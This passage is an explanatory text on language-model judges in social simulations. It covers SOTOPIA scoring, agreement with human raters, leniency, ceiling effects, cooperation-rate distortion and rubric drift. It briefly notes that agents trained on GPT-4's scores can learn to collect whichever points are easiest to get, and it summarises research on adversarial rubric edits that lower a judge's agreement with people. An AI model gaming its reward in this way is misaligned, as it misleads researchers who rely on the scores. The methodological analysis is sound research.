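Zhou and colleagues rate each agent on seven dimensions. They give no positive scores on two of these, secrets and social rules, because they see keeping secrets and obeying norms as the minimum to expect.

To test whether GPT-4's ratings resembled people's, the researchers recruited raters on Amazon's crowdwork platform. They accepted 43 of 235 applicants, rejecting those whose ratings correlated poorly with the researchers' own. Two people rated each of 222 episodes without knowing whether a model or a human had played a character. The table gives agreement among the raters as κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and agreement between GPT-4 and the average rater as a Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line.

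| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates | Among people (κ) | GPT-4 and people, model players (r) | GPT-4 and people, human players (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the agent gained or lost | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether relations improved or worsened | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
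| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent acted naturally and in character | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new, important information it gained | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it revealed what it wanted to hide | 0.95 | 0.22 | – |

When the players were models, GPT-4's scores agreed most closely with human scores on goals and money, and least on secrets, norms and knowledge. Goals and money are also the dimensions where a transcript most often contains a clear outcome, such as a price or an accepted request.

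In the secrets row, people agreed with one another almost perfectly, but GPT-4 hardly agreed with them. This is partly because leaks are rare. If nearly every episode deserves a 0, two people who write 0 nearly every time will have a high κ. But the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human scores depends on the few episodes in which somebody leaked something. GPT-4 also often scored secrets and social rules higher than any of the human raters did.

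These figures describe a model from 2023, and current models interpret conversations far better. The figures are still useful as the starting point for a method that many later simulations have copied.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a more detailed rubric that described each range of scores on each scale. For example, a relationship score between −5 and −3 meant a significant decline with increasing conflict. The added detail did not improve the judge's agreement with people. The correlation stayed at 0.71 for goals, but it fell from 0.45 to 0.35 for believability, from 0.22 to 0.03 for secrets and from 0.33 to −0.59 for social rules. The negative correlation means that the judge tended to give lower scores where people gave higher ones. Zhou and colleagues describe the overall change as slight, which is hard to reconcile with the result for social rules.

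Examples might have guided GPT-4's scoring better than descriptions did. The human raters saw sample ratings with comments. According to one comment, a relationship score of 5 is for something like strangers becoming best friends, so merely reaching an agreement deserves 0 or 1. According to another, winning a pizza counts as 1 point of material benefit. The GPT-4 prompts in the paper's appendix contain no such examples to show how much a point represents.

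The overall score in SOTOPIA is the average of the seven dimensions, and *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) keeps this definition. Because the dimensions have different ranges, a perfect agent gets 40/7, or about 5.7, and the worst agent gets about −4.3. Moving from 0 to −10 on social rules, which Zhou and colleagues reserve for serious crimes, lowers the score as much as falling from complete success to complete failure on one's goal. An agent can offset either loss by learning a great deal. Probably no one would choose these weights deliberately. They matter more when developers train on the ratings, as *SOTOPIA-π* does with GPT-4's scores, because an agent can then learn to collect whichever points are easiest to get.

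*SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the system, treats the seven dimensions as a default that users can change. A researcher can describe a new metric in a sentence, such as how well an agent negotiated its preferred starting date, and choose a range such as 1 to 5. The judge returns a score and its reasoning for each metric. The paper recommends this scoring for a quick preliminary look and does not claim that it is better than human evaluation. New metrics also have no figures for agreement with human raters, since the 2023 comparison covers only the original seven dimensions.

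The paper's demonstration scores a job negotiation with a points table instead of the seven dimensions. Candidates with a disagreeable personality reached no agreements but averaged 4,180 points, about half of the 8,400 available. This is puzzling because a rule that awards no points without an agreement would have given them 0.

### Outcomes that have no unit

Language-model judges are most useful where nobody can write a sensible payoff rule. One SOTOPIA character wants a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls, and another wants to share a blanket with a friend while staying warm. A designer could score these goals as yes or no, but if the partner stops texting after a screaming row, the character hasn't got quite what it wanted. A judge can record that the character achieved the goal but damaged the relationship.

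Judges can also recognise solutions that nobody listed in advance. In one episode, a friend asked GPT-4's character to take turns driving on a road trip, and the character suggested that they pull over and rest. A rule with the actions "drive" and "refuse" would probably record this as a refusal, although the suggestion deals with the tiredness that presumably prompted the request.

Some losses are visible only in the conversation. In one scene, a prisoner awaiting execution tries to persuade another to confess. She begins by revealing that she covered up a crime for her brother, but the other prisoner still refuses. A rule that counts confessions would record only a failed attempt at persuasion, while a language-model judge can also record that she gave away a valuable secret and got nothing in return.

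Broken promises are harder to judge. Suppose Dora tells Tom on Monday that she will work on the flood wall if he does, Tom works, and she stays in bed. The payoff rule records one worker and one non-worker. A judge given the narrative of both days can detect the broken promise only if it connects two distant passages and checks that Tom met the condition. SOTOPIA has no dimension specifically for promises, so the judge would decide how much the breach lowers Dora's scores for relationship and social rules.

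SOTOPIA's judge often agreed least with people on the things that only a judge can score. Relationships are a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.56 between the judge's scores and people's, but the human raters agreed so little with each other about relationships that matching their average is a modest achievement.

A judge can also apply a standard that doesn't suit the purpose of the simulation. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues point out in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) that researchers often treat more consistent and collaborative dialogue as better. Real people interrupt, repeat themselves and dodge questions. Smooth cooperation by everybody should count in a simulation's favour in a test of cooperative skill but against it if the aim is a faithful model of a committee meeting, yet a judge can give the same "collaborativeness"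 score in both cases.

### Newer judges and human raters

Kamoi and colleagues had language models continue real business meetings, government meetings and debates for 30 turns. OpenAI's o4-mini served as the judge, rating the conversations for consistency and collaborativeness from 1 to 10. Five people also rated 54 conversations, some human and some simulated by GPT-4.1, as a test of the judge.

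Kamoi and colleagues compared rankings instead of raw scores, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put all the conversations in the same order. The judge's correlation with people was 0.546 for consistency and 0.586 for collaborativeness, while people's correlation with one another was 0.521 and 0.441. They fairly conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree among themselves. But people did not agree very well, and even the highest of these correlations, 0.586, means that one ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

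A language-model judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with one another. One likely reason is that individual raters get tired, overlook things and differ on what a 7 means. A judge that applies the same interpretation throughout can match the raters' shared judgment more closely than any one of them does, though it can still make a systematic mistake.

Sentipolis reports higher agreement. Three graduate-level linguists rated some of its conversations using the same rubric as the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fu and colleagues report a pooled agreement of 0.825 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The highest figures they give for single dimensions are 0.732 for believability and 0.626 for emotional appropriateness. They attribute lower agreement on communication to the judge's scores clustering near the top of the scale.

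The pooled correlation can be higher than the correlation for any single dimension because pooling mixes dimensions with different typical scores. Suppose two raters score two conversations on empathy and communication. The first rater gives 2 and 3 for empathy and 8 and 9 for communication. The second gives 3 and 2 for empathy and 9 and 8 for communication. They disagree about which conversation is better on both dimensions, so the correlation within each dimension is −1. If we pool all four pairs of scores, the correlation is 0.95, because both raters gave low scores for empathy and high ones for communication. A researcher who wants to know which agent shows more empathy needs the correlation for empathy alone.

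The pooled α also treats the three linguists and Claude as four equal raters, so three of the six pairs of raters contain only humans. The linguists agreed closely with one another, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.940, which raises the pooled α. The average correlation between the linguists and Claude was lower, at 0.805, though still strong.

### The right order at the wrong level

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it cannot show whether the scores are right. If people give three agents 2, 4 and 6 and a judge gives them 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1, even though the judge's lowest score equals the people's highest and its scores are half as far apart.

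Something like this happened in SOTOPIA. The table compares average scores from GPT-4 as judge with average scores from people.

| Agent | Goal, GPT-4 as judge | Goal, people | Believability, GPT-4 as judge | Believability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 7.30 | 9.28 | 7.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 5.19 | 9.15 | 6.80 |
| Llama-2 | 5.38 | 4.27 | 8.10 | 4.28 |

People and GPT-4 ranked the three agents in the same order. But people found Llama-2 barely believable, while GPT-4 gave it 8.10, which would look excellent on its own. The best and worst agents differed in believability by 3.35 points in people's ratings and 1.18 in GPT-4's.

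The averages don't cover exactly the same episodes. GPT-4 also judged episodes with a fourth, weaker model, which Zhou and colleagues left out of the human ratings. But they found that agents do worse when they talk to weak partners, so those episodes should have lowered GPT-4's averages.

Researchers can't correct GPT-4's scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap between its scores and people's varies. As the judge, GPT-4 scored believability higher than people did by 1.65 points for the strongest agent and 3.82 for the weakest. On 20 especially hard scenarios, its goal scores were mostly lower than people's. When GPT-4 agents dealt with humans in these scenarios, the judge gave them an average goal score of 4.85, and people gave them 5.25. A correction based on the ordinary scenarios would have moved the scores for the hard ones further from people's.

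Kamoi and colleagues provide a clearer example, because their judge, o4-mini, also counted specific behaviours turn by turn. Across 1,080 turns, people found an average of 9.8 turns with unclear intent, while o4-mini found 42, more than four times as many. People found 33.4 interruptions and o4-mini found 12, about a third as many. The rank correlation between the judge and the people was 0.67 for both behaviours. A researcher could therefore use either of o4-mini's counts with some confidence to compare conversations, but a claim based on its count about how often simulated speakers interrupt one another would be badly wrong.

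Differences in how high judges score also affect how large an improvement appears. Fu and colleagues used three judges, whose rankings of the systems agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.895. All three scored communication between GPT-5.2 agents higher when the agents had lasting emotions, but the improvement was 70% in Claude's scores, 48% in DeepSeek-V3.2's and 21% in GPT-5.1's. The judges' scores for the improved agents were similar, between 9.2 and 9.6, but their scores for the original agents ranged from 5.4 to 7.6. The human comparison covers only Claude, and its correlations can't show which of the three percentages is most accurate.

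How accurate the scores must be depends on how researchers use them. To choose the better of two agents, researchers need scores that rank the agents correctly, at least when the two are not close together. To claim that agents achieve 76% of their goals, or that one society is twice as cooperative as another, they also need the score values to be accurate.

### Human opinion and known payoffs

If a language-model judge matched human raters in both how it ranked outcomes and how high it scored them, that would be almost enough to validate it for believability, which largely depends on what people find believable. Much the same is true of relationships and norms, although raters from one culture or profession may not represent others. Human ratings are the natural standard for all three, and a payoff rule would be a poor one.

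For a fruit sale, human ratings are only a substitute for the payoff, since a sale at 3 coins earns the seller 1 coin whatever anyone thinks of the conversation. Human raters can easily be impressed by the same things as a language-model judge, and their shared mistakes count as successes in a study of agreement. For example, if a human rater and a judge had both given 8 out of 10 for bargaining to the SidConArena agent that traded 3 points' worth of goods for 1, they would have agreed perfectly, but the agent would still have lost 2 points.

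The two standards give the same result when the question is narrow enough, as when the judge in Sadab and colleagues' tournament extracted dollar amounts. Questions such as "How well did this agent negotiate?" let a judge consider manner, effort and luck, so its scores can agree with human raters without tracking the money.

SOTOPIA compared GPT-4's ratings with human ratings, but its haggling scenarios could also have supported a comparison with known payoffs. The instructions in these scenarios give each side a target price, with a bonus for beating it and a penalty for missing it by a lot. If the bonus and penalty had a formula, code could have scored every completed sale from the final price. Zhou and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, as the phone buyer, sometimes opened at its full target of $454 and so ended up paying more, while a human buyer opened at $400 and often finished below $454.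 This difference can easily be measured in dollars, but GPT-4 and the human raters both scored it on a scale from 0 to 10.

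## Are model judges lenient, and what does leniency do to a cooperation rate?

Whether a score is lenient depends on the standard we compare it with, so a judge can be lenient by one standard and accurate by another. If the standard is the payoff, a judge is lenient when it gives 5 out of 10 for profit to a seller who sold no fruit and earned 0 coins. The standard can also be a rating from people or a checked fact, such as whether Dora turned up to work on the flood wall.

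A lenient judge is easy to confuse with a generous narrator. Suppose Dora writes that she will repair the whole wall alone before breakfast, and the game master, as narrator, lets her succeed. A judge that gives her full marks has scored the transcript correctly, and a payoff rule would reward her too. Human ratings of the same transcript can reveal a lenient judge but not a generous narrator, because the narrator's generosity is already in the text being rated. To detect it, researchers have to examine how game masters decide whether attempts succeed, for example by giving the same attempt to several game masters and counting how often it succeeds.

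An older study, *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), shows how much results can depend on the way an episode is produced. It ran SOTOPIA's scenarios with separate agents, each given only its own character's goal and secrets. It also ran them with a single model that was given all the characters' information and wrote the whole conversation as a script. GPT-4 judged 450 episodes of each kind. When GPT-3.5 generated the episodes, the scripts averaged 8.44 out of 10 for goal completion and the separate agents averaged 6.95. In a bargaining task, 94% of the scripts ended in a deal, compared with 30% of the conversations between separate agents, who tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

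This gap does not show that GPT-4 was a lenient judge, because it scored both kinds of episode and the episodes differed. A payoff rule would probably have favoured the scripts too, since a sale creates a surplus and a walkout doesn't. A single author writing both characters can steer them towards an agreement, as a generous narrator would. Part of the gap comes from that author knowing what both characters know. When separate GPT-3.5 agents could see each other's goals and secrets, their average score rose to 7.45, which closed about a third of the gap. The same change closed nearly all of it for Mixtral-8x7B, the other model in the study. Both models are long out of date, so the effect sizes are only of historical interest, but a high judged score can still come from how an episode was written.

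### Ratings with and without an objective standard

The most informative experiment on when leniency appears comes from personnel economics. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate people in three settings, each with a firmer standard than the one before.

Rilke and Sliwka first had GPT-5-mini rate the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). It gave nobody a 1 and only 0.4% a 2, while 60.6% got a 3 and 39% got a 4 or 5. These ratings alone don't establish an error, because no one can prove that a particular executive deserved a 1. Rilke and Sliwka then asked the model which fifth of the S&P 500 each executive belonged to. By definition, 20% belong in the bottom fifth, but GPT-5-mini put only 0.2% there. When it rated five executives in one prompt, it still put only 0.8% there, and the average rating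 went up.

In the next test, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them without knowing the level. When it rated them one at a time on the ordinary scale, it mostly gave the lowest-level applications a 2 or 3, and it rated the good ones more accurately. Rating five at once lowered the average and brought ratings closer to the intended levels. When the instructions also defined the scale in fifths, about 20% of applications landed in each category. The intended levels are a weaker standard than they look, because they are only what the writing model was asked to produce. If it can't write a really bad application, an accurate judge will seem lenient.

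In the last setting, real workers had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images. GPT-5-mini received the number of images a worker got right on one randomly chosen page of ten, along with the average and spread for all workers. When asked to sort workers into fifths, it put 22.3% in the bottom fifth and 22.3% in the top fifth, so it was no longer lenient.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge's ratings were almost exactly 20.2 plus 0.525 times the percentage correct on the page it saw. A worker with 30% on that page got about 36. That was close to the best available estimate of the worker's result over all ten pages, so it was less generous than it may look. The average worker scored 42.5%, and someone with 30% on a single page had probably been slightly unlucky.

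Human supervisors gave ratings about 10 points higher when they knew that the rating would determine the worker's bonus, whereas GPT-5-mini's ratings didn't change when it had the same information. Human ratings can therefore be a lenient standard themselves, particularly if raters sympathise with the people they rate.

With the typists, unlike the executives, the model received a number that measured performance and learned how everyone else had done. The study doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. A judge that reads how many tons of fish each villager caught, and what the average was, is in a similar position to the model judging the typists, while one that reads a quarrel about a blanket is closer to the model judging the executives. Leniency is therefore likely to be worst for outcomes that have no unit, which are also the ones for which researchers most need a judge.

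### Credit for the wrong answer

Leniency shows up in the executive ratings as an odd distribution. With yes-or-no judgments, researchers can measure it directly by counting how often a judge approves something that should fail. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by students, then had each model judge all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from six of the models.

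Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this *agreeableness bias*. It is hard to see in ordinary accuracy figures because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges called it invalid raised this to 30.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge at catching invalid feedback, rejected 53.5% of it, but also approved the smallest share of valid feedback, at 83.8%. With the four-judge rule, estimates of how much of a model's feedback was valid were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. These models date from 2023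 to 2025, and wrong advice about code can be hard to spot. It is easier to judge whether an agent turned up to mend a wall, but it may not be easier to judge whether its eloquent excuse for staying home counts as cooperation.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) studies leniency in a social simulation of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of $10 and a responder accepts or rejects it. In this version, the agents had up to five rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and in many games the agent also wrote down its beliefs, desires and intentions before acting.

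Three of the researchers and GPT-4o then answered yes or no, for 162 turns, to whether the action followed from the agent's reasoning and whether the reasoning fitted the agent's assigned character. GPT-4o's answers correlated with the human ones at only 0.28 overall. The correlation was 0.52 for whether a proposal followed from the reasoning behind it, but 0.03 for whether a responder's reasoning fitted its character.

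Yadav and colleagues read through the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human raters and found that GPT-4o often based its answer on the final decision, which they call an *action-centric outcome bias*. The human raters marked an agent down for incoherent reasoning, while GPT-4o passed it if the decision looked right under the rules of the game. These examples are better evidence of this bias than the correlation of 0.03, because the human raters also agreed much less with one another about character than about actions. GPT-4o had also written a third of the turns it judged.

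Outcome bias is an error only if the researcher is studying the agents' reasoning. A researcher who wants to know how often responders accept an offer needs only their decisions, and a payoff rule wouldn't use the reasoning. But if the question is whether an agent told to be fair reasons like a fair person, a judge that scores mainly on the decision will pass too many agents.

### Judges that score too low

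Model judges are not always lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, a different paper with the same main title as Jain and colleagues', Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models gave lower scores than humans did. Six models rated 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5, either alone or as a debating pair. In the main version of the debate, one judge was told to be strict and the other to be lenient. They read each other's scores and reasons over several rounds, and the final score was their average.

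| Judge | Essays, average score | Summaries, average score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single model | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Single model, told to be strict | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Strict and lenient models in debate | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral models in debate | 3.25 | 3.96 |

When a strict judge and a lenient one debated, the strict judge had more influence on the final scores. Working alone, the strict judge scored the essays 0.75 points below people and the lenient one 0.09 above, so their midpoint was about 0.33 below. After debating, the pair scored them 0.59 below. Debate itself was not the main cause, because two neutral judges who debated stayed close to the single judge. The effect also depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini's average score for the essays fell from 3.08 to 2.45 during the debate, while Gemma 3 27B's stayed close to the human average.

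Even the single judges scored a little lower than people, which seems to contradict the other studies. Their instructions probably explain some of this. For both tasks, Song and colleagues told the single judge to use the full range and not to give high scores based on a general impression. For the summaries, they also called it a "strict and consistent evaluator". Such wording can shift the average by a large fraction of a point. "Language models are lenient" is therefore too broad a claim, because leniency depends on the model, the rubric and the kind of text.

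Model judges in social simulations are sometimes harsher than people, too. On SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios, GPT-4 mostly gave lower goal scores than people did, and Kamoi and colleagues' judge found about four times as many turns with unclear intent as human raters did.

### From two error rates to a cooperation rate

Suppose a judge labels every decision in a simulation as cooperative or uncooperative. Let p be the true cooperation rate. The judge recognises a cooperative decision with probability s and wrongly credits an uncooperative one with probability f. It therefore credits s × p of all decisions correctly and f × (1 − p) of them wrongly, and the reported cooperation rate is, on average,

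r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Jain and colleagues use this equation for their code judges, but it applies to any yes-or-no label. Suppose a judge has s = 0.95 and f = 0.30, and a society cooperates in 40 of 100 decisions. The judge labels 38 of those 40 as cooperative, along with 18 of the other 60, so the measured rate is 56%. In a second society, which cooperates in 60 of 100 decisions, it labels 57 of the 60 and 12 of the other 40 as cooperative, so the measured rate is 69%. Both rates are too high, and the measured gap between the societies is 13 percentage points instead of 20.

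Rearranging the equation as r = f + (s − f) × p shows why. The reported rate can't fall below f or rise above s, and any difference between true rates is multiplied by s − f, which is 0.65 here. The next table compares this judge with a severe one that makes the opposite errors, and with one that has roughly the error rates of the code judges.

| True cooperation rate | Lenient judge (s = 0.95, f = 0.30) | Severe judge (s = 0.70, f = 0.05) | Judge like those for code (s = 0.96, f = 0.75) |
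|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 5% | 75% |
| 40% | 56% | 31% | 83% |
| 60% | 69% | 44% | 88% |
| 80% | 82% | 57% | 92% |
| 100% | 95% | 70% | 96% |

The lenient and severe judges shrink the gap by the same amount, although one reports much more cooperation than the other. *Judging the Judges* (2024) helps explain this with a simple model in which a judge applies the criteria properly with probability c and otherwise guesses, answering "correct" with probability g. Then s = c + (1 − c) × g and f = (1 − c) × g, so s − f = c. Both judges in the table apply the criteria 65% of the time. When they guess, the lenient one answers yes 86% of the time and the severe one 14%. In this model, leniency moves the reported rates up or down, while guessing shrinks the differences between them. Telling a judge to be stricter may therefore correct the level but leave the gap between two societies just as small.

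The same judge can overstate one society's cooperation and understate another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel when the true cooperation rate is f / (f + 1 − s), where f is the share of uncooperative decisions marked cooperative and s is the share of cooperative decisions marked cooperative. For the lenient judge, this is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 86%, and too low when it is above, because there are then few uncooperative decisions to credit by mistake. A researcher who tests the judge only on very cooperative agents could conclude that it is slightly severe, then use it on a society of defectors and measure 30% cooperation when the true rate is zero.

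Because of this shrinkage, a society that cooperates 50% more than another (60% against 40%) appears to cooperate only 23% more. The difference is also harder to detect. To distinguish the two societies with the same reliability, a researcher would need about 2.3 times as many independent decisions with the lenient judge as with perfect labels, and about 12 times as many with the judge in the last column.

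Wrongly crediting villagers with work matters most under a threshold rule like the one for the flood wall. When only two of the five villagers work, the lenient judge will still count the three workers needed in about 61% of episodes, assuming its errors are independent.

Anyone who knows s and f can invert the equation to estimate the true rate, but f is often hard to measure. If agents cooperate 92% of the time, a sample of 100 checked decisions contains only about eight uncooperative ones for estimating f. The equation also assumes that s and f are the same in both societies. If a judge is more lenient towards some agents than others, the society that cooperates less can appear to cooperate more.

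### The top of a ten-point scale

Leniency doesn't necessarily shrink the differences between scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, a judge that adds 1 point to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, but the gaps can shrink once scores reach the maximum and can't rise any further.

Suppose three agents in one society deserve 4, 6 and 8 for cooperativeness, and three in another deserve 6, 8 and 10. The averages are 6 and 8. A judge that adds 3 points but can't go above 10 gives the first group 7, 9 and 10 and the second 9, 10 and 10. The averages are now 8.7 and 9.7, so the gap has halved. The agents who deserved 8 and 10 now all score 10, so no later correction to these scores can separate them.

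Sentipolis, the simulation of agents with lasting emotions, seems to have had this problem with its communication scores, for which Fu and colleagues report a ceiling effect. The linguists who checked the judge agreed fairly well about communication (α = 0.737), so they could tell better conversations from worse ones. High scores alone would not have shown leniency, because the agents might have communicated very well.

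The scores for breaking social rules in Sentipolis also clustered at 0, the top of that scale. Three judges each rated three sets of agents without lasting emotions, and eight of the nine averages were exactly 0. For the GPT-5.2 agents with emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of −0.58, while GPT-5.1 again gave 0. Either Claude was too severe or GPT-5.1 was too lenient, but the linguists' ratings can't show which, because the conversations they rated contained almost no violations.

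The comparison of scripts with separate agents is a clearer case. Human raters found the scripts substantially more natural than the conversations between separate agents, which were often wordy and repetitive. GPT-4's believability scores hardly reflected this difference. For GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues report an average of 9.35 out of 10 for both. Naturalness is a large part of believability in SOTOPIA, but the score also covers whether agents stay in character, so GPT-4 and the human raters weren't rating quite the same thing. With averages that close to 10, the judge had little room to score the better conversations higher.

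Turning such scores into a cooperation rate can remove any remaining difference between the societies. Suppose a researcher counts every agent with a score of at least 7 as cooperative. If the agents received the scores they deserve, one of the three in the first society would qualify and two of the three in the second. The lenient judge gives all six at least a 7, so both societies have a cooperation rate of 100%.

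## What is rubric drift, and how can it be told from a change in behaviour?

Suppose a research group runs the flood-wall simulation in March and again in June, and the villagers' average cooperativeness score rises from 6.2 to 7.1. The villagers may have become more cooperative, or the judge may have begun to give higher scores for the same conduct. *Rubric drift* is a change in the standard a judge applies while the behaviour being scored stays the same, so a judge that is always equally lenient does not drift.

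Researchers use several names for this, and they don't all mean the same thing. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, write about "rubric-induced preference drift", which comes from edits to the rubric. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses "judge drift" for any change in how a judge scores, whether it comes from a new model version or a new prompt. The older term "criteria drift" refers to people who change their minds about what they want while they grade. Here, rubric drift can come from four sources:

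- someone rewords the rubric;
- a new model or version replaces the judge;
- the judge interprets the same words differently in different scenarios;
- the standard shifts as the judge works through a long transcript or a batch.

Random disagreement differs from rubric drift. A judge may give the same transcript a 6 and then a 7 under identical conditions, without any change in its standard. Most of the evidence on both comes from essays, chat replies and research proposals, and very little from social simulations.

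### Rewording the rubric

Ding and colleagues studied how far edits to a rubric can change a judge model's choices. The judge used the rubric to pick the better of two answers to a question, and the researchers compared its picks with human ones. They searched for wordings that kept the judge's agreement with people on one dataset, the benchmark, but lowered it on a second. In the most extreme case, which concerned harmful content, agreement rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the second dataset. For helpfulness, the largest fall was 9.5 percentage points. The edited rubrics also lowered the agreement of two other judge models on the second dataset.

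In blind comparisons, human evaluators tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. But the edited rubrics are worst cases, since the researchers were looking for harmful wordings. When they optimised a rubric for the benchmark alone, agreement on the second dataset fell by 1.5 points in the helpfulness example and rose by 2.4 points in the harmful-content one. So in a simulation, a new rubric that works well on fruit sales could still change the scores of flood-wall episodes.

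Edits meant to improve a rubric can also make it fail correct work. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had Claude models grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated computer systems. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check in the rubric. With a hand-written rubric, 97.2% of correct reports passed. Claude Opus then reviewed the rubric for ambiguity and gaps four times in a row. Afterwards, only 5.6% of the same reports passed in one run and 11.1% in another. The reviewing model had added requirements that were not part of the task, such as advice on how to fix each weakness.

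Rewording or reformatting a rubric can change scores even when its meaning stays the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of rubrics but kept their descriptions, and this affected every judge it tested to some degree. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also shift with the order in which a rubric lists its levels.

People often have good reasons to revise a rubric. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals grade a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper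 nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They argue that nobody can settle all the criteria before seeing the outputs.

A designer who reads the flood-wall transcripts and discovers Dora's cart might sensibly add "lending tools counts as cooperation" to the rubric. The new rubric is better, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones unless the judge rescores the earlier episodes with it.

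### Replacing the judge

The clearest evidence on judge updates comes from student essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve models score the same 977 Brazilian essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, using the same rubric. The twelve included five pairs of older and newer models.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 |
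| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They also differed in direction, with one Sonnet update making the judge more lenient and the next making it much more severe. Anyone who had switched the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two school years would have seen writing scores fall steeply, even if the writing had not got worse.

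Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, also found that newer judges are not consistently stricter. On machine-learning research proposals, Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5 (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average). GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on a set of 48 proposals.

A judge can also change without the researchers' knowledge. *QuantiBias* (2026) used a Gemini model to label answers and later had it relabel some of them. The share labelled "endorse" fell from 12.5% to 8.5% in one group of answers and rose from 18.9% to 20.4% in another, although the researchers had changed nothing. When a Claude judge relabelled 150 answers, its decisions on whether each was an endorsement matched its earlier ones 95.3% of the time.

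The same problem arises when readers compare social simulation scores across papers. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025) scored its SOTOPIA episodes with a 2023 version of GPT-4, while *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) used GPT-4o as its main judge. When the second paper repeated its scoring with Claude and Llama models as judges, the absolute scores changed. A higher goal score in a newer paper may therefore be partly due to a different judge.

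Asgari and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because swapping one Claude model for another changed their pass rates by only a few points. The rates probably changed so little because the rubrics consisted of specific yes-or-no checks. When they instead used a general scale from 1 to 5 and passed only reports with a 5, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. A vague rubric leaves more of the standard up to the model than a precise one does. "Rate cooperativeness from 0 to 10" is closer to the vague kind, so its scores are likely to depend heavily on which model is judging.

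### Words without a unit

Unlike a coin or a ton of fish, "fair", "cooperative" and "successful" have no unit that stays the same in every episode. In the fruit sale, "fair" might mean that buyer and seller split the surplus equally. At the flood wall, it might mean that everyone works, or that the ill stay home. At a shared lake, it might mean equal catches, or larger ones for villagers with no other food. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even a fairly detailed rubric leaves the model to decide whether a borderline case meets a criterion. People can reasonably disagree about such cases, so there may be no correct answer to check the model's score against.

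A judge may have good reasons to interpret a word differently in different scenarios. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) applied SOTOPIA's rubric to games with hidden roles, where some players have to deceive the others. A judge could reasonably decide that lying in such a game breaks no social rule, although the same lie in a phone sale would. If a judge makes that distinction, and the June simulation contains more games and fewer sales than the March one, the average score for social rules can improve even though the agents lie just as often.

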